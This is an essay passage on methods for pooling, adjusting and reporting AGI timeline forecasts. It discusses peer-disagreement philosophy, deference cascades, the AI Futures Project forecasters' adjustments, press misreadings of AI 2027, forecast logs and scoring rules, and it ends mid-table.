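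Sarma and colleagues make the broader claim that consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal", noting that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-centric models, which forecast from trends in computing power and investment, have all moved towards earlier dates. The methods do produce their forecasts differently. A survey can go wrong because its sample changed, and a compute-centric model because its author chose a poor growth rate. Such faults are unlikely to push every method the same way at about the same time, so the agreement is good evidence that the shift isn't a quirk of any one method.

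Agreement among researchers, forecasters and modellers is much weaker evidence that AGI is near than it would be if they had formed their views independently. They all watched the same language models improve, and many read each other's work. If that progress stops short of AGI, they will all be wrong for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues partly concede this, and add that all the methods share significant limitations. Elsewhere they complain that forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and ask for econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join in.

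### Sorting sources before pooling

The most useful remedy is to group sources by the data behind them instead of by who published them or what kind of method they used. For a forecast made at the end of 2026, the groups might look like this:

| Main data | Sources that rely on it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal scores up to October 2026 | METR's November report, the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, press coverage |
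| METR's time-horizon tasks | Every extrapolation of the time-horizon chart |
| Records of real work at OpenAI and Google | Naam |
| Researchers' views in December 2024 | The AI Impacts survey |
| The history of technology and of earlier attempts at AI | Semi-informative priors, base rates from older inventions |

A forecaster would make one forecast for each group, then pool the five. The groups aren't fully separate (Anthropic's models also appear on METR's chart), but this is far better than counting the first row several times because more people wrote about it.

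Many judgments don't fit in any single row, because the people who made them had read the evidence in all of the rows. This is another reason to keep models and judgments in separate pools, as Epoch did. Its review described the models as "prior-forming" and the judgments as "posterior-forming". A model can be a starting point that someone then updates on other evidence, and a judgment is what they believe afterward, so it usually includes the models already. A forecaster can avoid double counting either by starting from the models and applying likelihood ratios for the evidence they left out, or by pooling the judgments and adding only evidence that appeared after they were made. Comparing the two results is a good check, but multiplying them together would count the same evidence twice.

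When a judgment clearly reflects a piece of evidence already, an older version of it may be more useful. Lifland's median was about 2030 before the METR report and 2027 after it. A forecaster can start from the earlier median and adjust for the report, or use the later one and make no further adjustment for it. The first option takes more work, but it lets someone who doubts METR's 80% figure give the report less weight than Lifland did while keeping the rest of his reasoning.

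## Personal judgment and the errors it brings

Most people who pool forecasts of advanced AI already have an opinion about when it will arrive. They may add that opinion openly, as one more source or as a correction to a model, but it can also affect the forecast less visibly, through their choice of weights and inputs.

The weight given to personal judgment can change the forecast considerably. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, and five equally informed people give 30% on average. The pooled chance is 35% if all six views count equally, but 45% if the first person's view gets half the total weight.

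### Disagreeing with equally informed people

Philosophers call people "epistemic peers" if they are about equally likely to judge a question correctly. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the equal weight view, which is that a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as one's own.

In his main argument, two friends watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. They never learn the results. Suppose one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times and would conclude that they were the better judge. But they have learned only that the two disagree, which is no evidence about who is better, so the right confidence is 50%.

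The argument fits AI timelines well because forecasters won't know the results for years. Two forecasters can disagree every quarter and each feel that their own record is improving.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that people have limited evidence and respond to it imperfectly. Being rational includes allowing for this, and disagreement from a competent person is a sign that one may have made a mistake.

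Under Elga's full rule for the equal weight view, someone in a disagreement should put their chance of being right at what they would have expected before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. This doesn't always mean meeting in the middle. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can be confident, because before doing the sum that friend would have expected an absurd answer to be wrong.

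One objection is that people would have to give up nearly all their opinions on controversial subjects. Elga replies that real opponents are rarely peers in his sense. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Similarly, forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive usually also disagree about whether benchmarks measure useful ability and whether language models can have new ideas.

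This reply saves the theory, but as Elga accepts, it means people will mostly defer to those who already agree with them on related questions. Forecasters in either camp who follow this advice can ignore the other camp entirely.

*Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) rejects the equal weight view, which holds that peers who disagree should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own. In one of Kelly's cases, two peers study the same evidence. One gives a hypothesis a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%, which is what the evidence supports. Equal weighting would move both to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly would have to move as far as the one who misread it. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%. Under equal weighting, both should settle on 80%, and that estimate would count as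 reasonable even though it rests on two misreadings.

Kelly thinks the original evidence and other people's reactions to it both count. A mathematician with a valid proof should become less confident if a colleague rejects it, but need not move halfway to the colleague's view. As more colleagues independently reject the proof, their combined opinion counts for more and eventually outweighs the proof.

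He also argues that the equal weight view depends on every body of evidence supporting exactly one probability. If 70% and 65% are both reasonable readings of the same evidence, people who hold them have no reason to change their estimates. That seems right for timelines, where the evidence is too imprecise to settle whether a median should be 2031 or 2032.

Kelly's view is hard to use because a person who has misread the evidence feels just as sure as one who has read it correctly. A forecaster can act on it only when they can point to something others can check, such as an arithmetic error or a data set the other person didn't know about. Without that, a forecaster who claims to have read the evidence better is only restating the disagreement.

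Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further than Elga, arguing that one's own conviction should count no more than any other peer's and that the views of people who know more should usually dominate. In his example, Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, his peer, gives 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees would say 60%. Over thousands of trees, the outsider would do better than either of them, so Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too.

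Lewis accepts that a person may have evidence that experts lack, but suggests testing it by publishing it and seeing how much the experts change their views. If they barely change them, the evidence was probably weaker than it seemed. He is also unconvinced by attempts to dismiss experts as biased, because the critic may have the same bias and know less.

One objection to this much modesty is that modest people learn slowly, since they wait for others to change their minds. Another is that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred, but Lewis replies that people can develop and publish their own views while privately acting on the consensus.

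Deciding whom to defer to is a harder problem. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. With AI, a person could defer to the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, the forecasters on Metaculus or the staff of the leading companies. These groups give very different dates, so the choice of group nearly determines the answer. That choice depends heavily on the person's own opinion.

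Strong modesty also counts against itself, because most philosophers don't accept it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a fully conciliatory view gives incoherent advice about how to handle disagreement. He keeps a partial version, which recommends moving toward the other person's view on many questions but not on that one. Lewis makes much the same exception.

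The slowness can be corrected. Elga's 2006 paper describes how to defer to someone who has good judgment but lacks information:

P(H | advisor's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the hypothesis and X is whatever the advisor doesn't know. In his example, a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but the listener has secretly been seeding the clouds. The listener should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding.

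The right way to defer to an old survey is to update its answers on later evidence as the respondents would. Suppose a researcher in December 2024 gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, and would regard the evidence since then as three times as probable if AGI is coming by that date as if it isn't. Their odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, so deferring to them now means 43%. The likelihood ratio has to be the one the researcher would choose, because a forecaster who uses their own is relying on their own judgment instead of deferring.

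It seems sensible for someone who follows the field closely to give their own independent impression the same weight as a peer's by default. It deserves more weight only if they can name an advantage that their peers would recognize, and less if they are mostly repeating what they have read.

### When forecasters defer to each other

Modesty causes problems when everybody practises it. In Lewis's example, Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%. Charlie, who also starts at 40%, averages that with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60% and gets 60%. The average of the three original views is 53%. Adam has too much influence because Charlie hears his opinion twice, once from Adam and once through Beatrice.

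A reader's comment under Lewis's essay describes simulations in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each announces

guess = D × average of earlier guesses + (1 − D) × own observation

where D is the degree of deference. More deference makes the crowd's average approach the true weight more slowly. For 100 people with equally accurate observations, the rule works out as follows:

| Weight on the earlier guesses | The crowd's average is as accurate as |
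|---|---|
| None | 100 independent observations |
| 50% | About 42 |
| 80% | About 5 |

When people see earlier guesses before making their own, each later guess may be more accurate than one based only on that person's own observation. The crowd's combined estimate still gets worse, because the later guesses partly repeat the early ones, which are then counted many times.

Daniel Kokotajlo deferred to others in this way in his August 2026 forecast for an Automated Coder (AC). He lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift from 3.5 months to 5, partly because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt had a subjective sense that uplift was growing more slowly. That change alone moves his AC forecast about six months later.

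If Lifland also gives weight to Kokotajlo's figure, the reasoning becomes circular. Suppose Kokotajlo's own estimate is 3.5 months and Lifland's is 7 (an invented figure). Kokotajlo moves halfway to Lifland's estimate on a log scale, to 5. Lifland then moves halfway towards 5, to 5.9. Their estimates now look close, although neither has learned anything about coding. If they keep adjusting in this way, they meet at about 5.6 months. If Lifland had moved first, they would have met at 4.4.

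Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers, one "by my lights" (an independent impression) and one "all things considered", and to give others the first. Kokotajlo's explanation lets readers separate the two themselves, since they can reverse the 3.5-month adjustment.

Lasting disagreement within a group also has some value. When a reader pointed out in August that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not drawn closer together, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The equal weight view supports that concern, because it holds that peers who share their evidence should converge. But another reader preferred forecasters to keep a variety of views without pressure to conform. Anyone pooling their forecasts should want the same, because a second forecast adds little information if the two forecasters have talked themselves into agreement.

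### Three adjustments to one model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters ran their shared model with their own inputs and then adjusted the results by hand.

Kokotajlo adjusted the model's forecast the least. He moved its date for AC one month earlier because scaling the dates in *AI 2027* to the observed pace of progress pointed to mid-2027. He also became slightly more confident because the model's three ways of setting the requirement for AC had agreed. He knew of no other argument strong enough to change his forecast much.

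If his model's median was close to the simple calculation's May 2028, the one-month shift means he gave the *AI 2027* comparison a weight of about a tenth. That weight is reasonable for a method that overlaps so much with the others. The shift was also only a sixth of the delay caused by deferring to his colleagues on the doubling time. Comparing a model's output with the final forecast therefore misses most of the personal judgment when that judgment is in the inputs.

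Lifland's forecast for AC was later than the model's because he thought the model might contain unknown mistakes and suspected that a shortage of training data could slow progress more than it does in the model. He expected progress after AC to be faster than in the model, mainly because the model left out the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

He defended the allowance for unknown mistakes by pointing to his record. The group's earlier model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC. His own forecast had been 2030, and in August he thought that looked more accurate than the model's date. He made a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model better.

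But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was checking an old forecast against a newer one. Three months later, his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is presumably at least as hard to build, was 2027. If 2027 is right, the old model's date was too late and his adjustment increased the error.

Brendan Halstead saw reasons to expect AC both earlier and later than the model forecast. Early results from a test of research judgment suggested that AI was closer to human level than the group had thought, and the model used outdated data on computing power, which probably made its forecast too slow. But unreliable reasoning or misaligned goals might hold back AI coders, though he noted that the trend in uplift should already reflect some of this. Unknown problems could also cause delays. He thought the model was too confident overall, so he lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030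 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

A cut like this is easier to judge when it is written as a pool of the model's forecast and a "none of these" entry, which covers the case where the model is unsound. Halstead gave only his results, but if we assume he thought the model had an 80% chance of being sound, his figures imply a 20% chance of AC by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035 if it isn't. Someone who thinks 20% is too low in that case can dispute that number directly, which is hard to do with "10 points for unknowns".

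Unknown errors justify a wider distribution, with most of the extra width on the late side. They don't automatically justify a later median, because a model can leave out a shortcut as easily as an obstacle. Moving the median later requires a reason to think that obstacles are more common than shortcuts, but forecasts of benchmarks and revenue since 2025 have mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

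### Evidence on expert adjustments

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula can predict better than experts even if the weights it gives each factor are not carefully chosen. Equal weights often beat the experts, and so did random weights, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. Dawes thought people were good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. That supports using judgment to select the sources for a pool and a fixed rule to combine them.

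Later reviews found a smaller but consistent advantage for formulas over experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) put the average advantage of formulas at about 13%.

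These results don't show that forecasters should accept a timelines model's forecast without adjusting it. The formulas in such studies are usually based on many past cases with known outcomes. Nobody has been able to test a model of AC against even one arrival, and the model's inputs are themselves judgments.

Company sales forecasts are a closer match for personal adjustments to a model, because planners see a computer's forecast and then change it. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests the planners were too optimistic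 about sales.

The size of a change probably matters because people make large changes when they know something definite, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they merely feel like improving the number. In Meehl's well-known example of definite knowledge, a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, so we should overrule the formula. The danger is that people too often think they have knowledge this decisive.

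By this standard, Halstead's point about outdated figures for computing power is a good reason to adjust, because it identifies something missing from the model and the direction of the error. Correcting the data and rerunning the model would be better still. Kokotajlo's one-month adjustment is too small to be worth making, although it can hardly do harm in a forecast that is uncertain by years.

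Instead of adjusting a model's forecast, a forecaster can average it with their own. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, found that in five business forecasting tasks an equal average of the manager's forecast and the model's beat either alone. To do the same, a timelines forecaster can write down their own forecast before running the model and then average the two, since a forecast made afterwards will be influenced by the model's answer.

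Forecasters can also test whether their adjustments help by recording the model's figure next to their own each time they adjust a prediction about next year's benchmarks or revenue. After 20 or 30 results, they will know whether they improve on the model and whether they tend to adjust it in one direction. This record won't settle how well they adjust arrival dates, but it is better evidence than remembering one time they were right.

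### Choosing inputs with the answer in view

A person who has already seen the result can usually find respectable reasons for the weights that produce the date they expected. Epoch AI's staff got results ranging from 16% to 41% from the same five models, which leaves plenty of room to do this. It can happen without dishonesty, because the person rechecks the inputs when the answer looks wrong and stops when it looks right.

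Small changes add up quickly if they all go the same way. In this table, every input to Kokotajlo's uplift calculation moves by 10%:

| | All towards an early date | His medians | All towards a late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift now | 2.2x | 2x | 1.8x |
| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | 4.5 months | 5 months | 5.5 months |
| Uplift at AC | 18x | 20x | 22x |
| AC arrives | January 2028 | May 2028 | October 2028 |

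The forecast moves by nine months, and nobody could object to any single input.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote that they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views when they chose their inputs. They tried not to look at results while choosing, except for Lifland, who saw the simplified uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs. His inputs may still be right, but if his uplift forecast agrees with his earlier views, that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if he had not seen the output.

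Not looking at the forecast while choosing the inputs protects only partly against bias, because anyone can see that a shorter doubling time means an earlier date. Kokotajlo's median for AC was mid-2028 in April, and a new method with new inputs gave May 2028 in August. Either a sound method or unconscious steering toward the earlier answer would produce such close dates, and even Kokotajlo can't be sure which did.

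The simplest precaution is to fix the weights in advance. The forecaster writes down each source's weight, the reason for it and the pooling rule, and dates the note before calculating anything. If they later find a real mistake, they can change the weights but should report both results. This takes almost no effort and exposes changes made for convenience.

Hiding the output gives stronger protection. A colleague can run the calculation and hold back the answer until the inputs are final. If the forecaster needs to see results to find faults in the model, the colleague can add the same secret number of months to every date. The forecaster can then check that the curves have sensible shapes and respond properly to changes, without knowing the real dates. Particle physicists use a similar method to avoid steering a measurement towards the value they expect.

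Somebody else can also set the weights, working from a description of each source's method, data, track record and date, but not its forecast. Hiding the forecast works badly for famous sources, since people in the field already know roughly what the AI Futures Project predicts. The other person will have opinions about timelines too, so it is better to ask three or four people who disagree and average their weights.

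Two forecasters who disagree can swap weights to see whether the weights explain their disagreement. For example, they might use the same two sources, one giving a 60% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and the other 2%. The forecaster who expects early arrival puts 80% of the weight on the first source and gets 48%. The one who expects late arrival puts 20% on it and gets 14%. When they swap weights, each gets the other's original result, so the weights explain their whole disagreement. If the first forecaster had still got the higher number after the swap, they would know to look at how they read the sources. Each then has to say what is wrong with the other's weights without mentioning the arrival date they lead to. If neither can, averaging the two sets of weights is fair.

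### Old forecasts, midpoints and friends

People who have published a forecast tend to stay near it. They start from the old number, and a large change looks like an admission of error. Changing it can also take a lot of work. For example, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved later. The team could defend keeping 2027 because it was still close to the mode, but Lifland adds that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes.

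A forecaster can guard against anchoring by rebuilding the forecast from current evidence without looking at the old one, then explaining the difference. Another check is the direction of past revisions, since a forecaster whose dates keep moving the same way may be changing them too little each time. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, in April, August and November. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only a hint, and the series of surprises that year could also explain the moves.

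Splitting the difference can produce a date that nobody has a reason to believe, even though it looks fair and avoids an argument. Benjamin Todd found this when his forecasts fell between two possible trends. Lewis, despite favoring modesty, makes a similar point that when experts cluster into camps, the positions in between become less plausible. A forecaster can test the midpoint by describing how the world would have to develop for it to be right. If they can't, the forecast should keep both peaks of probability.

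Friends and colleagues can move a forecast without providing any new evidence. The researcher Abram Demski, debating Tsvi in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, writes that over the past few years his timelines have depended heavily on whom he talked to last. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with Tsvi or Sam Eisenstat, and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau.

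Forecasters most easily recall the arguments from their last conversation, and friends often share one another's assumptions. These shared assumptions are harder to notice because, on Elga's account of peers, the people who seem most worth listening to are those who already agree with the forecaster on related matters.

Forecasters can catch unjustified shifts in their views by writing down their forecast before and after a conversation. If the forecast has changed and they can't name the fact or argument responsible, they should change it back. Demski chose to defend his view against Tsvi in public, which is a good test of whether it rests on more than the influence of people around him. Someone whose median swings between five and thirty years could also combine the estimates from both states of mind, as if they came from two sources, instead of reporting the more recent one.

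### Unwelcome evidence and the wish to persuade

People look for faults in evidence they dislike and accept the rest more easily. Since every study has faults, they usually find some. For example, METR's study of developers probably understates how much AI helps with coding, and Anthropic's staff surveys probably overstate it. People will remember the fault in whichever source conflicts with the dates they favor, so someone who favors early dates will remember the fault in METR's study.

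Even a mild discount on unwelcome evidence builds up. Suppose evidence arrives in pairs, with one item doubling the odds of early arrival and the other halving them. A fair reader who starts at 50% stays there. A reader who also starts at 50% but hopes for early arrival doubles the odds for each favorable item and divides them by only 1.5 for each unfavorable one. After five pairs, this reader is at 81%.

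When judging a study, it helps to ask whether one would have accepted it if it had found the opposite. It is better to write down the standards first (sample size, who took part, whether anyone measured the outcome directly) and apply them to every study. Lewis's question for people who dismiss experts, "How are you better?", also applies here. Critics who say that company staff believe in short timelines because their friends do should ask whether their own friends have influenced them in the same way.

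The wish to persuade is different because the forecaster may be quite aware of it. Tsvi says at the outset that he wants to argue that AGI isn't extremely likely to arrive within ten years, because he thinks people working to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if it does. His arguments may still be right, and his openness lets readers allow for the motive. The danger is that a forecaster who wants to persuade will choose a date for its effect on the audience.

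The same pressure exists on the other side. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team wanted to reach a wide audience and thought a concrete story would make the subject feel more pressing. He also said they included a second, happier ending partly so that readers wouldn't think them more confident than they were. Nothing in his account suggests they picked 2027 for effect. But a story set in 2045 would have felt less pressing, so the team had reason to be especially careful about the year.

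Forecasters who want to persuade people often confuse how likely something is with how much it matters. If AGI by 2028 would be dangerous enough, a 10% chance may justify preparing for it. Raising the figure to 50% to make people act doesn't strengthen the case for preparing, and it misleads anyone who uses the forecast for another purpose. Forecasters should settle the probabilities before deciding what to recommend, and ask themselves whether they would give the same numbers in a private bet.

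## How to report a personal estimate and the reasoning behind it

A published forecast reaches people who can't question its author. Some want to check it, others want to add it to a pool of their own, and most will see only one sentence of it in the news. Between them, they need the following:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The milestone, with a test that would settle whether AI has reached it | Nearly identical wordings have produced dates decades apart |
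| The conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown | Readers who want to know what will actually happen must add the excluded cases back |
| Probabilities for several years or several percentiles, including "never" | A lone year could be a mode or a median, and gives no idea of the spread |
| The sources, their dates and their weights | Readers can spot evidence they have already counted and replace anything stale |
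| The pooling rule | The same two forecasts can give 7% or 31% |
| The result before and after any adjustment by hand | Readers who trust the sources more than the author's instincts can use the earlier figure |
| The result under other reasonable weights | It shows whether an argument about the weights is worth having |
| What would change the forecast, and by how much | Readers can update it if the author doesn't |
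| The date of the forecast | Three months of news moved some forecasts by years in 2026 |

### How newspapers misread *AI 2027*

The authors of *AI 2027* published most of this, and newspapers still got their forecast wrong. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, defined a superhuman coder with numbers. An AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They also gave a median and an 80% range for each method:

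| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| Estimating the gaps between a benchmark and real work | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Final forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

The published inputs show a disagreement that can't be seen in the medians in the top row. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. At their doubling time of 4.5 months, this 80-fold difference would put their forecasts more than two years apart if the trend were steady. The accelerating curves in the model probably removed most of that gap.

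The supplement is less clear about its conditions. It starts by assuming that no government or company slows AI down, but describes the final forecast as taking geopolitics into account.

The scenario's title gave only the year, which was the most likely one rather than the median. When the scenario launched, Astral Codex Ten labelled it better, as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

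At the end of 2025 the group announced a new model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and several newspapers compared its dates with 2027. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* carries the Guardian's article, which begins with Kokotajlo rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". In its clarification of January 2026, AI Futures Project lists three kinds of error in the coverage:

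- Some papers implied that the group had been confident about 2027.
- Some compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input takes its median value, which can differ a good deal from the model's median date.
- Some presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when the site was using Lifland's inputs.

The group accuses the Guardian of all three. The charge about confidence seems harsh. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Antena 3's Romanian retelling of the article, reports that the article called 2027 the "most likely" date and mentioned that other team members expected later ones. It also quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. A careful reader of the article could have worked out that its main comparison was wrong.

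Other outlets simplified further. TechCentral.ie says the group expects autonomous coding in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027". Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* calls 2027 "a central estimate", which most readers would read as a median.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to the start of 2035, a delay of about three and a half years if "2031" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes. The group doesn't list another mismatch, which is that the new model's Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the old superhuman coder. The easier milestone should come sooner, so correcting for this would make the delay longer.

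The group accepts some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) on 22 November 2025, several weeks before the Guardian's article, but they described the medians there only as "somewhat longer" than 2027. According to a reply under AI Futures Project's post, the group wrote to every publication, and the only one that answered denied making any mistake.

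News reports focus on what has changed, and if a forecaster doesn't publish the change, journalists will subtract whichever two dates are easiest to find. The opening paragraph of an update should give the old and new figures for the same milestone and statistic.

Lifland and colleagues opened their November 2026 update with the finding that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains this correctly in the body and keeps the condition that nobody deliberately slows development. But according to its summary line, the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved five months earlier. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had in fact moved by at least a year, since he had given it a 50% chance before 2029 and now thought it likely in 2027. The update's opening gave no figure for that move, and "five months"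 was the nearest thing to one.

Headlines leave out even more information. In the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which could mean a probability of 5% or 65%. A forecaster who expects readers to remember only one thing should make it a probability by a named year, such as "30% by the end of 2030", because readers can't mistake that for the most likely arrival year.

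### Stating how firm an estimate is

Muehlhauser (2017) set out a standard for Open Philanthropy called reasoning transparency, which means that a reader should be able to see how the author reached a conclusion and how much to trust each step. He mainly recommends opening with a summary that links to the supporting detail, indicating which considerations matter most, and stating how confident the author is in each major claim and what kind of support it has. He complains that scientific papers often give little indication of how confident their authors are in different claims, or cite a whole book without a page number.

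A measured doubling time and a guessed requirement for the milestone may appear in the same table of a timelines forecast and look equally solid, so the forecaster should label which is measured and which is guessed. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland, explaining why he and Kokotajlo disagree about Automated Coder, guesses that the biggest difference outside the model is "a pure vibes-level difference" about where coding agents are heading. Admitting this is more useful than inventing a respectable argument afterwards, because readers know not to look for hidden evidence.

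Sometimes an author can't show the evidence for a claim, as with the redacted material behind METR's report on Anthropic. A forecaster who relies on that report should say so and give the forecast both with and without it.

Another standard is to report the estimate's resilience, meaning how easily it would change with further thought or evidence. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) argues that an author who feels unsure about a best guess of 37% should not replace it with "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely", because the vaguer version loses information. He recommends giving the 37% together with its resilience, for example by saying that another hour's thought would probably move it up or down by a factor of two.

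A forecast's resilience, or how little the forecaster expects further research to change it, is different from the width of its distribution. One person may have studied the question for years and have an 80% interval from 2028 to 2070 that more reading would not narrow. Another may reach the same interval in an afternoon and expect to change it next week. Someone pooling the two forecasts has reason to give the first person more weight, and the second has more to gain from further research.

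A statement of resilience also has to be consistent with the estimate. An author who expects further study to raise the estimate, on average, should raise it now. For example, suppose the author says that further study could change an estimate of 37% by a factor of two, up to 74% or down to 18.5%. If both changes were equally likely, the average would be about 46%, and the author should report that instead. An estimate of 37% is consistent only if the downward change is twice as likely as the upward one.

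One objection to Lewis is that people take precision as a sign of expertise, so "12.4%" from someone who knows nothing will sound better informed than "10%" from someone who knows the subject. Reporting the estimate's resilience alongside it solves this only if readers see it. Whole percentages seem precise enough for timelines.

### Keeping a dated log

AI Futures Project's clarification also contains a history of both forecasters' medians for AGI. Part of Lifland's reads as follows:

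| Date | Median | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten, but partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model gave earlier dates than he expected |
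| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI was slowing developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Intermediate results from the new model |

His largest revision was 12 years, and it is one of two whose reasons he can't properly remember. He is unusually honest about this, but neither he nor anyone else can now check whether the revision was justified. A forecast log has to record the reasons for each change when the change is made.

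The early entries in Kokotajlo's history don't all measure the same thing. The 2018 median of 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave for 2040 or earlier. The November 2020 entry concerns a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry concerns the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Each entry in a log should therefore name the milestone and give both the median and the probability of reaching the milestone by each of a few years. Using the same years in every entry lets readers see how far the forecast moved without fitting curves.

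A log should also separate updates based on new evidence from corrections. Lifland and Jurkovic did this well by adding dated notes to their original page. In one note, four days after publication, they changed the end of a range from 2050 to "after 2050". In another, they disclosed a programming error that had shifted the model's median by about nine months. In a list of medians without notes, such a correction could be mistaken for evidence that AI is progressing faster or slower.

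A reader of the clarification asked which of their earlier views the forecasters now disagreed with, which the dates can't show. Readers would probably learn more from a sentence about that in each entry than from the new median.

### Scoring

A forecaster who publishes probabilities should say in advance how to score them. For a yes-or-no question with a date, such as whether AI reaches a milestone by the end of 2030, the usual scores are the two that Sevilla used to compare pooling rules:

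Brier score = (p − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the forecast, and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Logarithmic, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 1.61 | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

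Forecasts of 0.1% and 2% get nearly the same Brier score even when the event happens, so the logarithmic score is the better test for someone whose plans depend on anticipating an unlikely early arrival.

Forecasters can expect their best result on both scores if they publish the probability they believe. Someone who believes q but publishes p can expect a Brier score that is worse by (p − q)². Publishing 50% to alarm people while believing 20% therefore worsens the expected score by 0.09. Rounding 37% to 40% worsens it by only 0.0009, so Lewis's argument against rounding matters little in practice in the middle of the scale. It matters much more near the ends, since rounding 2% down to zero risks an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score.

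A whole distribution needs a score that gives some credit for being close. The continuous ranked probability score does this by applying the Brier score to every date in turn and adding up the results. A simpler yearly version is

score = sum over years of (cumulative probability at the end of the year − outcome by then)²

Suppose two forecasters both have a median at the end of 2032:

| By the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
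|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Wide forecast | 5% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 65% |

Adding up the eight years gives these scores, with a third forecaster who names 2032 and allows for nothing else:

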